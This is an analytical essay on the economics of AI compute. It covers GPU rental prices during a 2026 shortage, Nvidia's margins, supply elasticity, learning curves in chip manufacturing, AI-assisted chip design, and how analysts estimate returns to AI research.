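SemiAnalysis argues that d is low. If AI tools return five to ten times their cost, rents could rise a long way before users cut back. But that figure is an average, and d depends on the return to the last dollar spent. A customer who earns back ten times the cost on the best tasks may earn very little on the least valuable ones.

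### Chips, rents and results

"The price of compute" can mean the price of a chip, the rent for an hour of its use, or the cost of getting a given result from an AI model. The price of a chip depends on the total rent its owner expects it to earn over its life. The rent depends on how scarce working chips are today. The cost of a result also depends on how efficiently the software uses the chip.

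These prices can move in opposite directions. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), also published by SemiAnalysis, compares two chips from Nvidia, the dominant supplier: the H100, released in 2022, and the GB300, from the later Blackwell generation. A GB300 costs about 70 percent more to own and run, but in the best configurations it produces about 17 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per second at the same numerical precision. Each token therefore costs about a tenth as much.

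Something similar happened in the market in autumn 2026. Rents for the B200, another Blackwell chip, had risen 48 percent since late August, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026) that draws on several news reports. Over the same period, Anthropic's token prices fell 49 percent.

Modellers have to choose the price that matches their equation. Physical compute should be priced per calculation, which means dividing the chip's rent by its speed. A modeller who instead uses the cost of a result, and then multiplies compute by algorithmic efficiency, counts software improvements twice.

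### The rise in rents

H100 rents had been falling for more than two years before the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives a typical range for one-year contracts of $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. The middle of the range then rose 38 percent, from $1.70 in October to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected a further fall, because Blackwell chips were arriving that could do the same work more cheaply.

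A dollar then bought 28 percent less H100 time. At the scaling-law slope of 4.5 index points per doubling of compute, a firm that rented all its training compute at the new price would lose about 2 points on the capabilities index. Few leading firms did so, because they mostly rent large clusters on four- or five-year contracts. The one-year rent is the right price for deciding whether to add a cluster, but it overstates the effect of the increase on a large developer's whole budget.

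Some of the scarcity didn't appear in prices. Providers seldom change their prices for on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long contract, and by February 2026 they had none left to rent. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which mixes posted prices with contract surveys, stayed near $2.80 from October to March despite the shortage.

### Where rents stood in autumn 2026

By mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rents for newer chips then began to fall. The figures below come from Ornn, which compiles indexes from completed deals. SpaceX资讯 reposted them from the Chinese news service Cailianshe in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

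| Chip | Date of peak | Rent per hour in late November | Change since peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | mid-October | $10.87 | down 24 percent |
| B200 | 8 November | $9.07 | down 8.8 percent |
| H200 | 11 November | $6.53 | down 16 percent |

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so it is odd that it costs more than twice as much. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the two indexes. Changes within one index are more reliable than comparisons between them.

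SemiAnalysis' survey showed that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell by 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply, not weaker demand, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Nvidia's partners were adding more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building 3 gigawatts. New American export rules also forced overseas customers to give up about 300 megawatts, which then needed new tenants.

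SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and rents chips to rival AI firms, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh notes that its largest customers were already paying about that much, so the cut removed only a scarcity premium on small clusters. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others for early 2027 at about $5 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply".

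Rents didn't fall everywhere. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that clusters of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected ones were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, but large training runs need tightly connected clusters, which are harder to assemble. In the Beijing region, where export controls restrict supply, the monthly rent of an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026).

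AI shares fell sharply during the same weeks, but the timing gives little reason to think this lowered rents. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). B300 rents had been falling since mid-October, and B200 and H200 rents peaked a few days after the drop. Falling rents may instead have lowered share prices on 24 November, when SemiAnalysis published its report on SpaceX's price cuts and shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out AI chips, fell by 11 percent.

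A long slump in share prices could still reduce chip rents later, since start-ups that can't raise money can't rent chips. Some are already trying to rent out reserved servers they no longer need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

### What holds supply back

The quickest source of supply is chips that someone else stops using, which can reach a new customer within weeks or months. New servers take longer. In March 2026, cloud companies were quoting June or July for new Blackwell clusters, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A firm that suddenly had more money to spend therefore had to wait about half a year for new servers.

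Advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, can expand in roughly a year because packaging lines are simpler to build than chip factories, which usually take several years. Nishball and colleagues expected TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced processors, to run its 3-nanometre production above its nominal capacity in the second half of 2026. Memory factories were already more than 90 percent full.

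Memory makes up 63 percent of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In early 2026, contract prices for some types of memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result, so for a few months the surge in demand reduced the supply of new capacity.

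Power can take the longest to secure, because a data center that needs new transmission lines or substations may wait several years for a grid connection. Local opposition can also delay or block permits, and chipmakers can do little about it. These delays limit the amount of compute more than they raise its running cost. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. With so much money tied up in hardware, developers may find it worth paying for expensive stopgaps such as on-site gas turbines, and the shortage raised turbine prices too.

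### Nvidia's margin

Scarcity is only one reason chips are expensive. Nishball and colleagues put Nvidia's target gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at around 75 percent, which means customers pay about four times what the product costs to make.

In the textbook model, a monopolist maximises profit by setting its margin at 1/d, where d is the elasticity of demand for its product. A 75 percent margin corresponds to a d of about 1.3. If d were below 1, Nvidia would gain by raising its price, because it would earn more revenue from fewer chips. Either demand for Nvidia's chips is more elastic than SemiAnalysis's account of AI demand implies, or Nvidia is holding its prices down.

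Nishball and colleagues believe that Nvidia is holding its prices down. They estimate that a cloud company needs to charge at least $4.92 an hour for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, to earn its usual return. If customers paid as much per calculation as they do for a GB300, Rubin would rent for up to $12.25 an hour. Nvidia could therefore raise server prices by about 40 percent and still offer customers cheaper compute than before. They suggest that it doesn't because it wants to avoid antitrust action and keep customers from switching to other chips. TSMC has also charged less than it could.

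Because of this restraint, rents are a better guide than Nvidia's prices for measuring the response to demand. When Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, it has to decide who gets the chips, and those buyers keep the difference. An analyst who compared Nvidia's prices with its shipments would see shipments rise sharply while prices barely moved, and would greatly overestimate the supply elasticity.

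Nvidia's margin could also change. Suppose memory prices doubled and components were the only production cost. Nvidia would have to raise its price by 16 percent to keep the same dollar profit on each chip, or by 63 percent to keep the same percentage margin. Competition that pushed the margin from 75 to 50 percent would halve the price without any improvement in manufacturing.

### How elastic is supply?

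Measuring the supply elasticity requires a change in demand while the conditions of supply stay the same. In the AI industry, both have been changing quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Yet one-year H100 rents fell from about $2.80 in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025. Better chips and new factories had made more supply available at every price, so dividing the change in quantity by the change in price would give a negative number that doesn't measure how sellers respond to prices.

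After October 2025 both sales and rents rose. If sales grew 2.5-fold over the following year while H100 rents rose from $1.70 to $2.74, the implied elasticity of supply (the ratio of the log changes) is about 1.9. That is probably too high, because chipmakers would have expanded even at constant rents. If sales would have doubled anyway, the elasticity is only about 0.5. The calculation also combines two different rent indexes, so it supports little more than the conclusion that the supply response within a year was limited.

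### Scarcity amid rapid growth

Supply grew fast throughout the shortage, though more slowly than the roughly sixfold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates for 2023. JPMorgan's June forecast, which Parekh quotes, has shipments of AI chips rising from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. The number of chips shipped would therefore grow by about 60 percent in 2026 and 40 percent in 2027, and better chips account for the rest of the growth in computing power. According to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

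Rental prices for computing power rose because demand grew even faster than supply. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

For customers who want a fixed level of performance, the shortage was a small interruption to falling costs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Its *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) puts the average at about 13. At that pace, a 38 percent rise in rents offsets six to seven weeks of falling costs.

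A developer who wants the largest possible training run loses more. If a budget buys 28 percent less compute, and compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year, the loss equals about four months of growth. Better algorithms don't fully make up for it, because rivals have them too, and a firm at the frontier would have used them along with the chips it can no longer afford.

### How firms adapt

Firms short of compute can ration it. Nishball and colleagues describe Anthropic restricting Claude Code, its programming assistant, to subscribers paying at least $100 a month and blocking some outside software that used it heavily. Anthropic also charged six times the normal price for a faster version of its Opus model. Such pricing directs scarce chips to the customers who value them most and raises revenue that can pay for more chips later.

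Firms also move compute between uses. SpaceX offered to rent outside chips to serve Grok's users so that it could use the capacity it kept at its Colossus 2 data center only for training. Others kept old hardware for longer. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, some until 2028. This adds to supply, since an owner who expected to scrap a chip after four years may run it for six. Chips cannot stay useful indefinitely, however. Ekrem Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, finds that the median posted price of the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, although the mix of listings also changed.

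Higher rents also make efficiency work more valuable. In one set of tests that Nishball and colleagues cite, software improvements alone raised the output of a B300 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second. Firms would have wanted most of these gains at any rent, so the shortage doesn't explain all of them. But when a firm can't buy more chips, it can serve more customers only if its engineers get more out of the chips it has.

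Anthropic's customers shifted most of their use from the mid-sized Sonnet model to the larger, more expensive Opus, even though using smaller models is another obvious way to save compute. For many tasks, they evidently valued better results more than cheaper tokens.

### A lasting response or a passing shortage?

A shortage pushed SemiAnalysis' H100 rental price index to $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, but it had fallen to $2.79 by July 2025. The price cuts of November 2026 look like the start of a similar correction, although B200 rents were still far above their August level.

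Some of the rise was also likely to reverse because buyers' reactions to the shortage had made it worse. SemiAnalysis describes cloud companies ordering hardware early to avoid further price increases, while customers who had on-demand chips refused to give them up. Once people expect rents to fall, firms cancel orders and return chips they were keeping just in case. SpaceX's customers can end their contracts on 90 days' notice, so a large amount of capacity could return to the market quickly.

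Even in the long run, a model cannot always ignore the effect of demand on the price of compute. A single jump in demand creates a shortage that ends when supply catches up. If demand grows quickly but steadily, manufacturers can plan for it and may avoid a shortage. But if growth keeps speeding up, orders based on last year's trend will always be too small, and a new shortage will begin before the old one has ended. The self-sustaining acceleration described in the previous section is growth of this kind. A model that predicts it while holding the price of compute on its past trend leaves out the negative loop when that loop would be strongest.

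## Does rising demand eventually make computing power cheaper?

The orders that pushed up chip rents in 2026 also paid for new factories and for research on the next generation of chips. Over several years, that spending can make compute cheaper than it would have been without the boom. Manufacturers cut their costs as they gain experience running the factories. Companies do more chip research when the market is bigger, because a better design earns more when more people buy it. The AI systems that run on the chips can also help engineers design better ones.

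A model with a fixed price trend implies that computing costs fall by the same percentage each year regardless of how much the industry produces, that chip research keeps its historical pace even if the market triples or collapses, and that AI helps chip designers no more than earlier design software did.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Modellers often extend the idea to costs, and use the name Moore's law for a constant percentage fall each year:

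cost = c₀ · e^(−mt)

The main alternative is Wright's law. Theodore Wright found in 1936 that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls as the cumulative number built, Z, rises:

cost = c₀ · Z^(−b)

The learning rate is then 1 − 2^(−b).

If output has long grown at a constant rate g, cumulative output grows at that rate too, and Wright's law becomes cost = c₀ · e^(−bgt). This is Moore's law with m = bg, so both laws fit data from such a period equally well. In practice output fluctuates, but most of the fluctuations average out in cumulative output because it is a sum over many years.

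Suppose that chip output has doubled every year and the cost of a unit of compute has fallen by 20 percent a year. Both laws fit this record perfectly, one with a fall of 20 percent per year and the other with a fall of 20 percent per doubling. Then output growth halves, so that output doubles only every two years. If the cost is 100 at that moment, it develops as follows:

| Years after the slowdown | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half of the past decline due to each |
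|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| 5 | 33 | 47 | 39 |
| 10 | 11 | 26 | 17 |

After one year, compute costs nearly the same under Wright's law as under Moore's law, but after ten years it costs about two and a half times as much under Wright's law.

If output growth doubled in a boom instead of halving, the cost under Wright's law would be 13 after five years, compared with 33 on the old trend. But in the first year it would be only 7 percent below trend, too little to offset a shortage that had just raised rents by 38 percent.

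### Nordhaus's objection

The forecast therefore depends on how much of the past decline came from experience. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) warns of serious problems with relying on learning curves and uses a simple model to show why modellers who do so tend to overestimate the effect of experience.

Suppose the true cost is c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−at), where a is the yearly progress that would have happened without any experience, for instance because of better machine tools from another industry. Buyers respond to lower prices with an elasticity of demand d, and sales also grow at a rate n for unrelated reasons. If output grows steadily, an analyst who compares costs with cumulative output and ignores time will find

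measured b = (a + bn) / (ad + n)

This estimate equals the true b only if a is zero. With some outside progress, the estimate is too high as long as b times d is below 1. The analyst credits experience with the outside progress, and the falling price causes part of the growth in output.

Estimating the learning rate from costs and output alone can greatly overstate it. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by 10 percent, and outside progress cuts them by another 10 percent a year. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of 1 and grows by 50 percent a year for reasons other than price. Costs then fall by 18 percent a year while output grows by 83 percent, and the measured learning rate is 20 percent, twice the true one. Even if experience had no effect, the same method would yield a learning rate of 13 percent.

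When output has grown steadily, adding a time trend to the calculation does little to show whether time or experience lowered the cost, because the two rise together. *Bending the learning curve* points out that climate modellers have the same difficulty with the learning curves they use for wind and solar power.

### Evidence from wartime production

Researchers need a case in which output didn't grow smoothly and changed for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price, and orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Ford's output of its M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour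 needed to build each car kept falling as the total number built rose.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets. The learning rates below follow from their estimates of how changes in cost relate to changes in cumulative output.

| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16 percent | 14 percent | 33 percent |
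| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7 percent | 4 percent | 60 percent |
| Contract prices, seven procurement branches | 12 percent | 7 percent | 54 percent |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. This is good evidence against the suspicion that learning curves are a statistical illusion. Including a time trend could change the estimated effect of experience more than tenfold in Nordhaus's data, but it made little difference for most products in the wartime labour data. Lafond and colleagues think this is because output in Nordhaus's data grew almost exponentially. Still, all three learning rates fall once time is included, two of them by more than 40 percent, so Nordhaus was right that leaving out time overstates the effect of experience.

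The contract prices are the weakest evidence of the three. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the margin of error is wide. They also had no product-level data on research, so some of the effect they attribute to experience may come from research that expanded along with production. Wartime factories built long runs of nearly unchanged designs, whereas chipmakers replace their designs every few years.

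### Learning in chip factories

Early in a chip's production, as much as 90 percent of a factory's output can be defective, but with practice that figure can fall below 10 percent. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this learning for seven generations of memory chips, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares, assuming that a firm with a larger share can charge a larger markup.

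The learning rate averaged 20 percent. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country.

Irwin and Klenow also added a time trend, which lowered the average learning rate only to 18 percent but changed the estimates for some chips much more. The rate fell from 18 to 1 percent for 1-megabit chips and rose from 19 to 32 percent for 4-megabit chips. The increase makes sense only if 4-megabit chips would have become steadily more expensive to make without the gains from experience. Estimates shift like this when the effects of time and experience are hard to separate.

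For AI chips, the most important result may be that experience with the previous generation clearly lowered costs in only two of seven cases. Much of the long-run fall in the cost of compute comes from new generations of chips, so a modeller who applies a 20 percent learning rate to all the compute ever sold assumes that learning carries over between generations, which Irwin and Klenow mostly did not find. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of memory chips, finds less learning after accounting for firms making several products at once, and more learning early in a product's life.

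Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied processors and other non-memory chips. Their data are 17,089 survey responses from firms that design chips and pay others to make them, covering 2004 to 2019. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

- 4.5 percent if suppliers learn only from their own output of the same technology;
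- 12.4 percent if they also learn from their output of other technologies;
- 22.3 percent, with a range of 16 to 28, if they learn from suppliers abroad as well.

The case for including foreign experience rests on the prices latecomers charged. When Chinese factories began to make 90-nanometre chips, they started at much lower prices than Taiwanese and Japanese factories had, and then cut them slowly. Their own experience can't explain the low starting prices, because they had none with that technology.

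Goldberg and colleagues allow for a separate cost effect in every quarter, which removes improvements that reached all factories and technologies at once and so meets part of Nordhaus's objection. But a technology's equipment improves while its cumulative world output grows, so better equipment would look like learning from abroad. They accept that this part of the measured learning may not be learning by doing in the strict sense. Because the data identify only each factory's country, they also treat all the factories in a country as one firm. Their estimate of learning across technologies may therefore include some learning between firms in the same country, which could be one reason it is higher than Irwin and Klenow's.

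A manufacturer may sell cheaply today to gain experience it can use later, so learning can lower prices before it happens. Goldberg and colleagues calculate that Taiwanese prices would typically be about 9 percent higher if suppliers ignored this benefit. This incentive may be another reason TSMC has charged less than it could.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes learning in chip factories to deliberate work on raising the share of usable chips, rather than to production volume itself. Firms lose some of this knowledge when they move a process to another factory, because it is specific to the original one. A surge in orders could temporarily slow learning if it leaves engineers no time to experiment.

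### What a larger market does for chip research

Demand for chips may have done much to sustain Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up its pace has taken more and more researchers. Chip sales had to pay for many of them.

Intel spent about 11 percent of its revenue on research and development between 1993 and 2004, and its rival AMD spent about 20 percent, according to *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011). These shares stayed fairly constant, so research budgets rose and fell with revenue. This doesn't prove that higher sales cause more research spending, since successful research also raises sales, but it fits that explanation better than the idea that research budgets follow a fixed schedule regardless of sales.

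How much the extra research improves chips depends on the return to research, which Davidson and colleagues estimate at 5 for hardware. Suppose chip quality doubles every two years, λ is 0.5, and a permanent rise in demand doubles research effort relative to its old path. Chips would then be 15 percent better than on the old trend after one year and about three times as good after ten. The eventual gain would be 32-fold, which is hard to believe, but the estimate of 5 ignores any help from research in other fields. Physical limits would probably reduce the gain as well, and doubling the budget won't double research effort if experienced chip engineers are scarce and their pay rises.

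In Epoch AI's GATE model, rising demand can lead to research that makes chips more efficient, up to a limit the user can set. An optional setting lowers investment to account for research benefits that go to others. A chipmaker that expects rivals to copy its ideas will spend less on research than the size of the market would justify.

### Competition among chipmakers

Lower production costs reach buyers only if chipmakers pass them on. Production costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's price, so if they fell by 20 percent and Nvidia kept the same dollar profit on each chip, the price would fall by about 5 percent. More competition could force a larger price cut, but it could also change how much chipmakers invest in better designs.

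Goettler and Gordon studied this trade-off for Intel and AMD, which together sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers. In their model, both firms choose prices and research spending, and customers decide whether to replace the processor they already own. They fitted the model to data from 1993 to 2004 and simulated the market without AMD.

Without AMD as a competitor, Intel would have innovated 4.2 percent faster. Processors don't wear out quickly, so a monopolist competes with the processors it has already sold and has to offer something better to sell to the same people again. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements. As a monopolist, Intel could have charged more for each upgrade, so it would have had more reason to develop one.

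Buyers were still worse off by $12 billion a year because prices were 50 percent higher. Processor performance doubled about every seven quarters in this period, and a 4.2 percent faster pace would shorten that to 6.7 quarters. At that rate, faster progress would take about 24 years to offset the higher price in performance per dollar.

Competition's effect on innovation reverses if first-time buyers arrive fast enough, because upgrades then matter less. Competition is also better for innovation when customers care a lot about quality and little about price. The AI chip market in 2025 and 2026 looks closer to these conditions than the personal computer market did, since most buyers were adding chips, not just replacing old ones, and many would pay a great deal for better ones. So competition may well speed up innovation in AI chips, although Goettler and Gordon didn't study a market in which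 the largest customers can design their own chips.

These customers have become Nvidia's most serious competitors. Google has designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, for about a decade, and Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of them. That month, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom also announced plans for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. Amazon has its own line, called Trainium.

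Rising demand encourages such projects because a firm pays for a design only once. Suppose it costs $2 billion to develop a chip that provides compute at half Nvidia's price. A firm that would otherwise spend $1 billion on Nvidia's chips loses money on the project, while one that would spend $20 billion saves a net $8 billion.

Nishball and colleagues believe the threat from custom chips has held back Nvidia's price increases, and so far it seems to have done that more than it has cut Nvidia's margin. In a shortage, custom chips help less than you would expect from their number, because most of them need the same TSMC factories and scarce memory as Nvidia's chips.

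### AI that helps to design chips

The best-known case of AI-assisted chip design is also the most disputed. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google described an AI system, later named AlphaChip, that decides where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory. It places the blocks one at a time and learns by trial and error which layouts keep the wiring short and uncrowded. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who can need months, and that Google had used it for its next TPU.

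Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested a reconstruction of the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that a commercial tool and a search technique from the 1980s usually did better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng's team hadn't first trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early. Skipping the training on earlier chips is a serious flaw, because the system's main selling point is that it improves with experience. But Google's evidence comes largely from its own chips, which outsiders can't examine, so the size of the system's advantage over good conventional software remains uncertain.

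Google reported a more modest example in 2025. AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to computer code, found unnecessary bits that could be removed from a circuit TPUs use to multiply matrices. Engineers included the change in an upcoming chip. Conventional design software later found the same improvement independently.

Even a large advantage in one step would have a limited effect on the whole project. If layout takes three months of a two-year design, doing it instantly shortens the design time by an eighth, and the factory still needs months to make the first chips. To push the cost of compute well below its old trend, AI would have to speed up most of the other steps too, including testing and manufacturing, or find designs that people would have missed.

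## Do firms' choices change how productive AI research is?

The return to research, r, measures how much better algorithms get as research effort grows. A modeller who fixes r assumes that research gets harder at a pace firms can't influence, and Bloom and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for that assumption. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports their finding that US growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) quotes the 13-year figure but disputes their method.

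On this view, researchers make the easy discoveries first, and firms' choices of staff and projects matter little. But analysts can't observe r, so they infer it from growth in algorithmic efficiency and research effort, and firms' decisions affect both.

### How analysts measure r

Dividing the growth of A by the growth of R gives r only on a balanced growth path. In general, with growth rates in logarithms, the idea production function implies

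yearly change in log(growth of A) = λ × (growth of R) − β × (growth of A)

When growth is steady, the left side is zero and dividing the growth rates gives r exactly. When firms change their spending, the ratio takes time to settle again. Suppose r is 1 and research effort goes from doubling every year to tripling. Three years later, dividing the growth rates gives 0.98 if λ and β are both 1, but only 0.77 if both are 0.2. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) likewise finds that the method works well when effort keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small.

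Research effort is hard to measure because it combines researchers (L), experimental compute (E) and inference compute (K), which here means the compute that runs AI systems helping with research. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share S of research spending:

growth of R = S_L × (growth of L) + S_E × (growth of E) + S_K × (growth of K)

Each input should be weighted by its elasticity, which equals its share of spending only if firms minimise their costs. Suppose a firm spends 30 percent of its research budget on staff. If it has divided the budget well, an extra dollar adds as much research whether it goes to staff or compute, since otherwise the firm would have moved money from one to the other. Increasing staff by 1 percent costs 0.3 percent of the budget and so adds 0.3 percent to research effort. This reasoning fails in a shortage. A firm that can't get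 all the chips it wants at the going price spends too little on them, so their share of spending understates their contribution.

Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that effort triples every year is based on limited data: staff numbers at leading AI firms have grown two to three times a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3 times. The lack of a figure for inference compute's share of spending mattered little until recently, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose this compute went from 0.05 to 5 percent of research spending. Weighting its growth by the final share would imply that it raised research effort by 26 percent, while using the initial share would imply 0.2 percent. Updating the weight continuously gives about 5 percent.

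### Three times a year or ten?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of nearly three times a year. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. For the whole of training, Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of 3.5 times a year by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10 times a year for the whole of training, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates, about 60 times a year, by tracking the model that reaches each level of capability with the least compute.

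| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | r if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end of range | 2 times | 0.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining only | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, high end of range | 50 times | 3.6 |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60 times | 3.7 |

The most important question is whether r is above 1, the threshold for a software loop to accelerate on its own, and these estimates don't settle it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but these too depend on limited data. Dividing a 2026 figure for algorithmic progress by an older figure for effort would also be a mistake. If progress has sped up to 10 times a year because firms now put far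 more into research, r may not have changed.

The estimates differ partly because firms keep their training compute secret and analysts have to make assumptions about who has the best algorithms. Ho and colleagues assumed that all firms' algorithms are equally good at any given time. Ho now accepts that this is false and that correcting for it might make measured progress up to nine times slower. MIRI's figure is also high because a latecomer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. One such model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the original, so it is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can move.

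Ho suspects that better data explain most of the measured progress. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to account for that. AI firms now spend billions of dollars on data, including environments where models practice by trial and error. The formula for research effort above has no term for this spending. If data spending has grown faster than the other inputs, analysts have credited researchers with gains that firms bought from data suppliers, and r is lower than it looks.

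### Gains that depend on compute

Growth in training compute may also explain much of algorithmic progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2, and their benefits overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains implies that a modern model is 22 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the innovations together made it only 8 times as efficient.

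Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. It was 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times at reaching a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that all the innovations since 2012 raised efficiency 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, a little below the 2.5 that Cunningham and colleagues quote. The switch to Transformers and the better balance between model size and data that came with Chinchilla account for 88 percent of this gain, measured in logarithms. In a small training run, the same innovations may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year.

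If effort had tripled each year, r would be about 0.7 at the frontier but only 0.25 at a small, fixed scale. Effort probably grew more slowly in the 2010s, which would raise both numbers by the same factor. Forecasters can use the frontier figure if they assume training compute keeps growing, but not if they are forecasting a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips, because part of the measured progress came from growth in compute.

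Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Instead of the usual C = A × T, where C is capability and T is training compute, they write

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10 and A is 100, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Doubling A changes nothing, because the firm lacks the compute to use better algorithms. Doubling T instead raises capability to 400. An analyst who uses the usual formula would measure algorithmic efficiency as C/T and conclude that it doubled from 10 to 20, although nobody has discovered anything. If compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year and effort triples, this analyst would report that algorithms also improve by a factor of 4.5 a year and that r is 1.4, even though the true return to research at fixed compute is zero.

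Reality lies somewhere between the two formulas, and there are reasons to doubt that it is close to the extreme one. Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, making it thousands of times smaller than leading models, so extrapolating to the frontier would turn a small error in the measured slopes into a large one. They had little earlier work to guide them in tuning large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the Transformer's advantage. They also ran no experiments on data. Ho and colleagues had found only negligible changes in slope in the historical record, though Epoch AI doubts that the record is good enough to show them. Capabilities also improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

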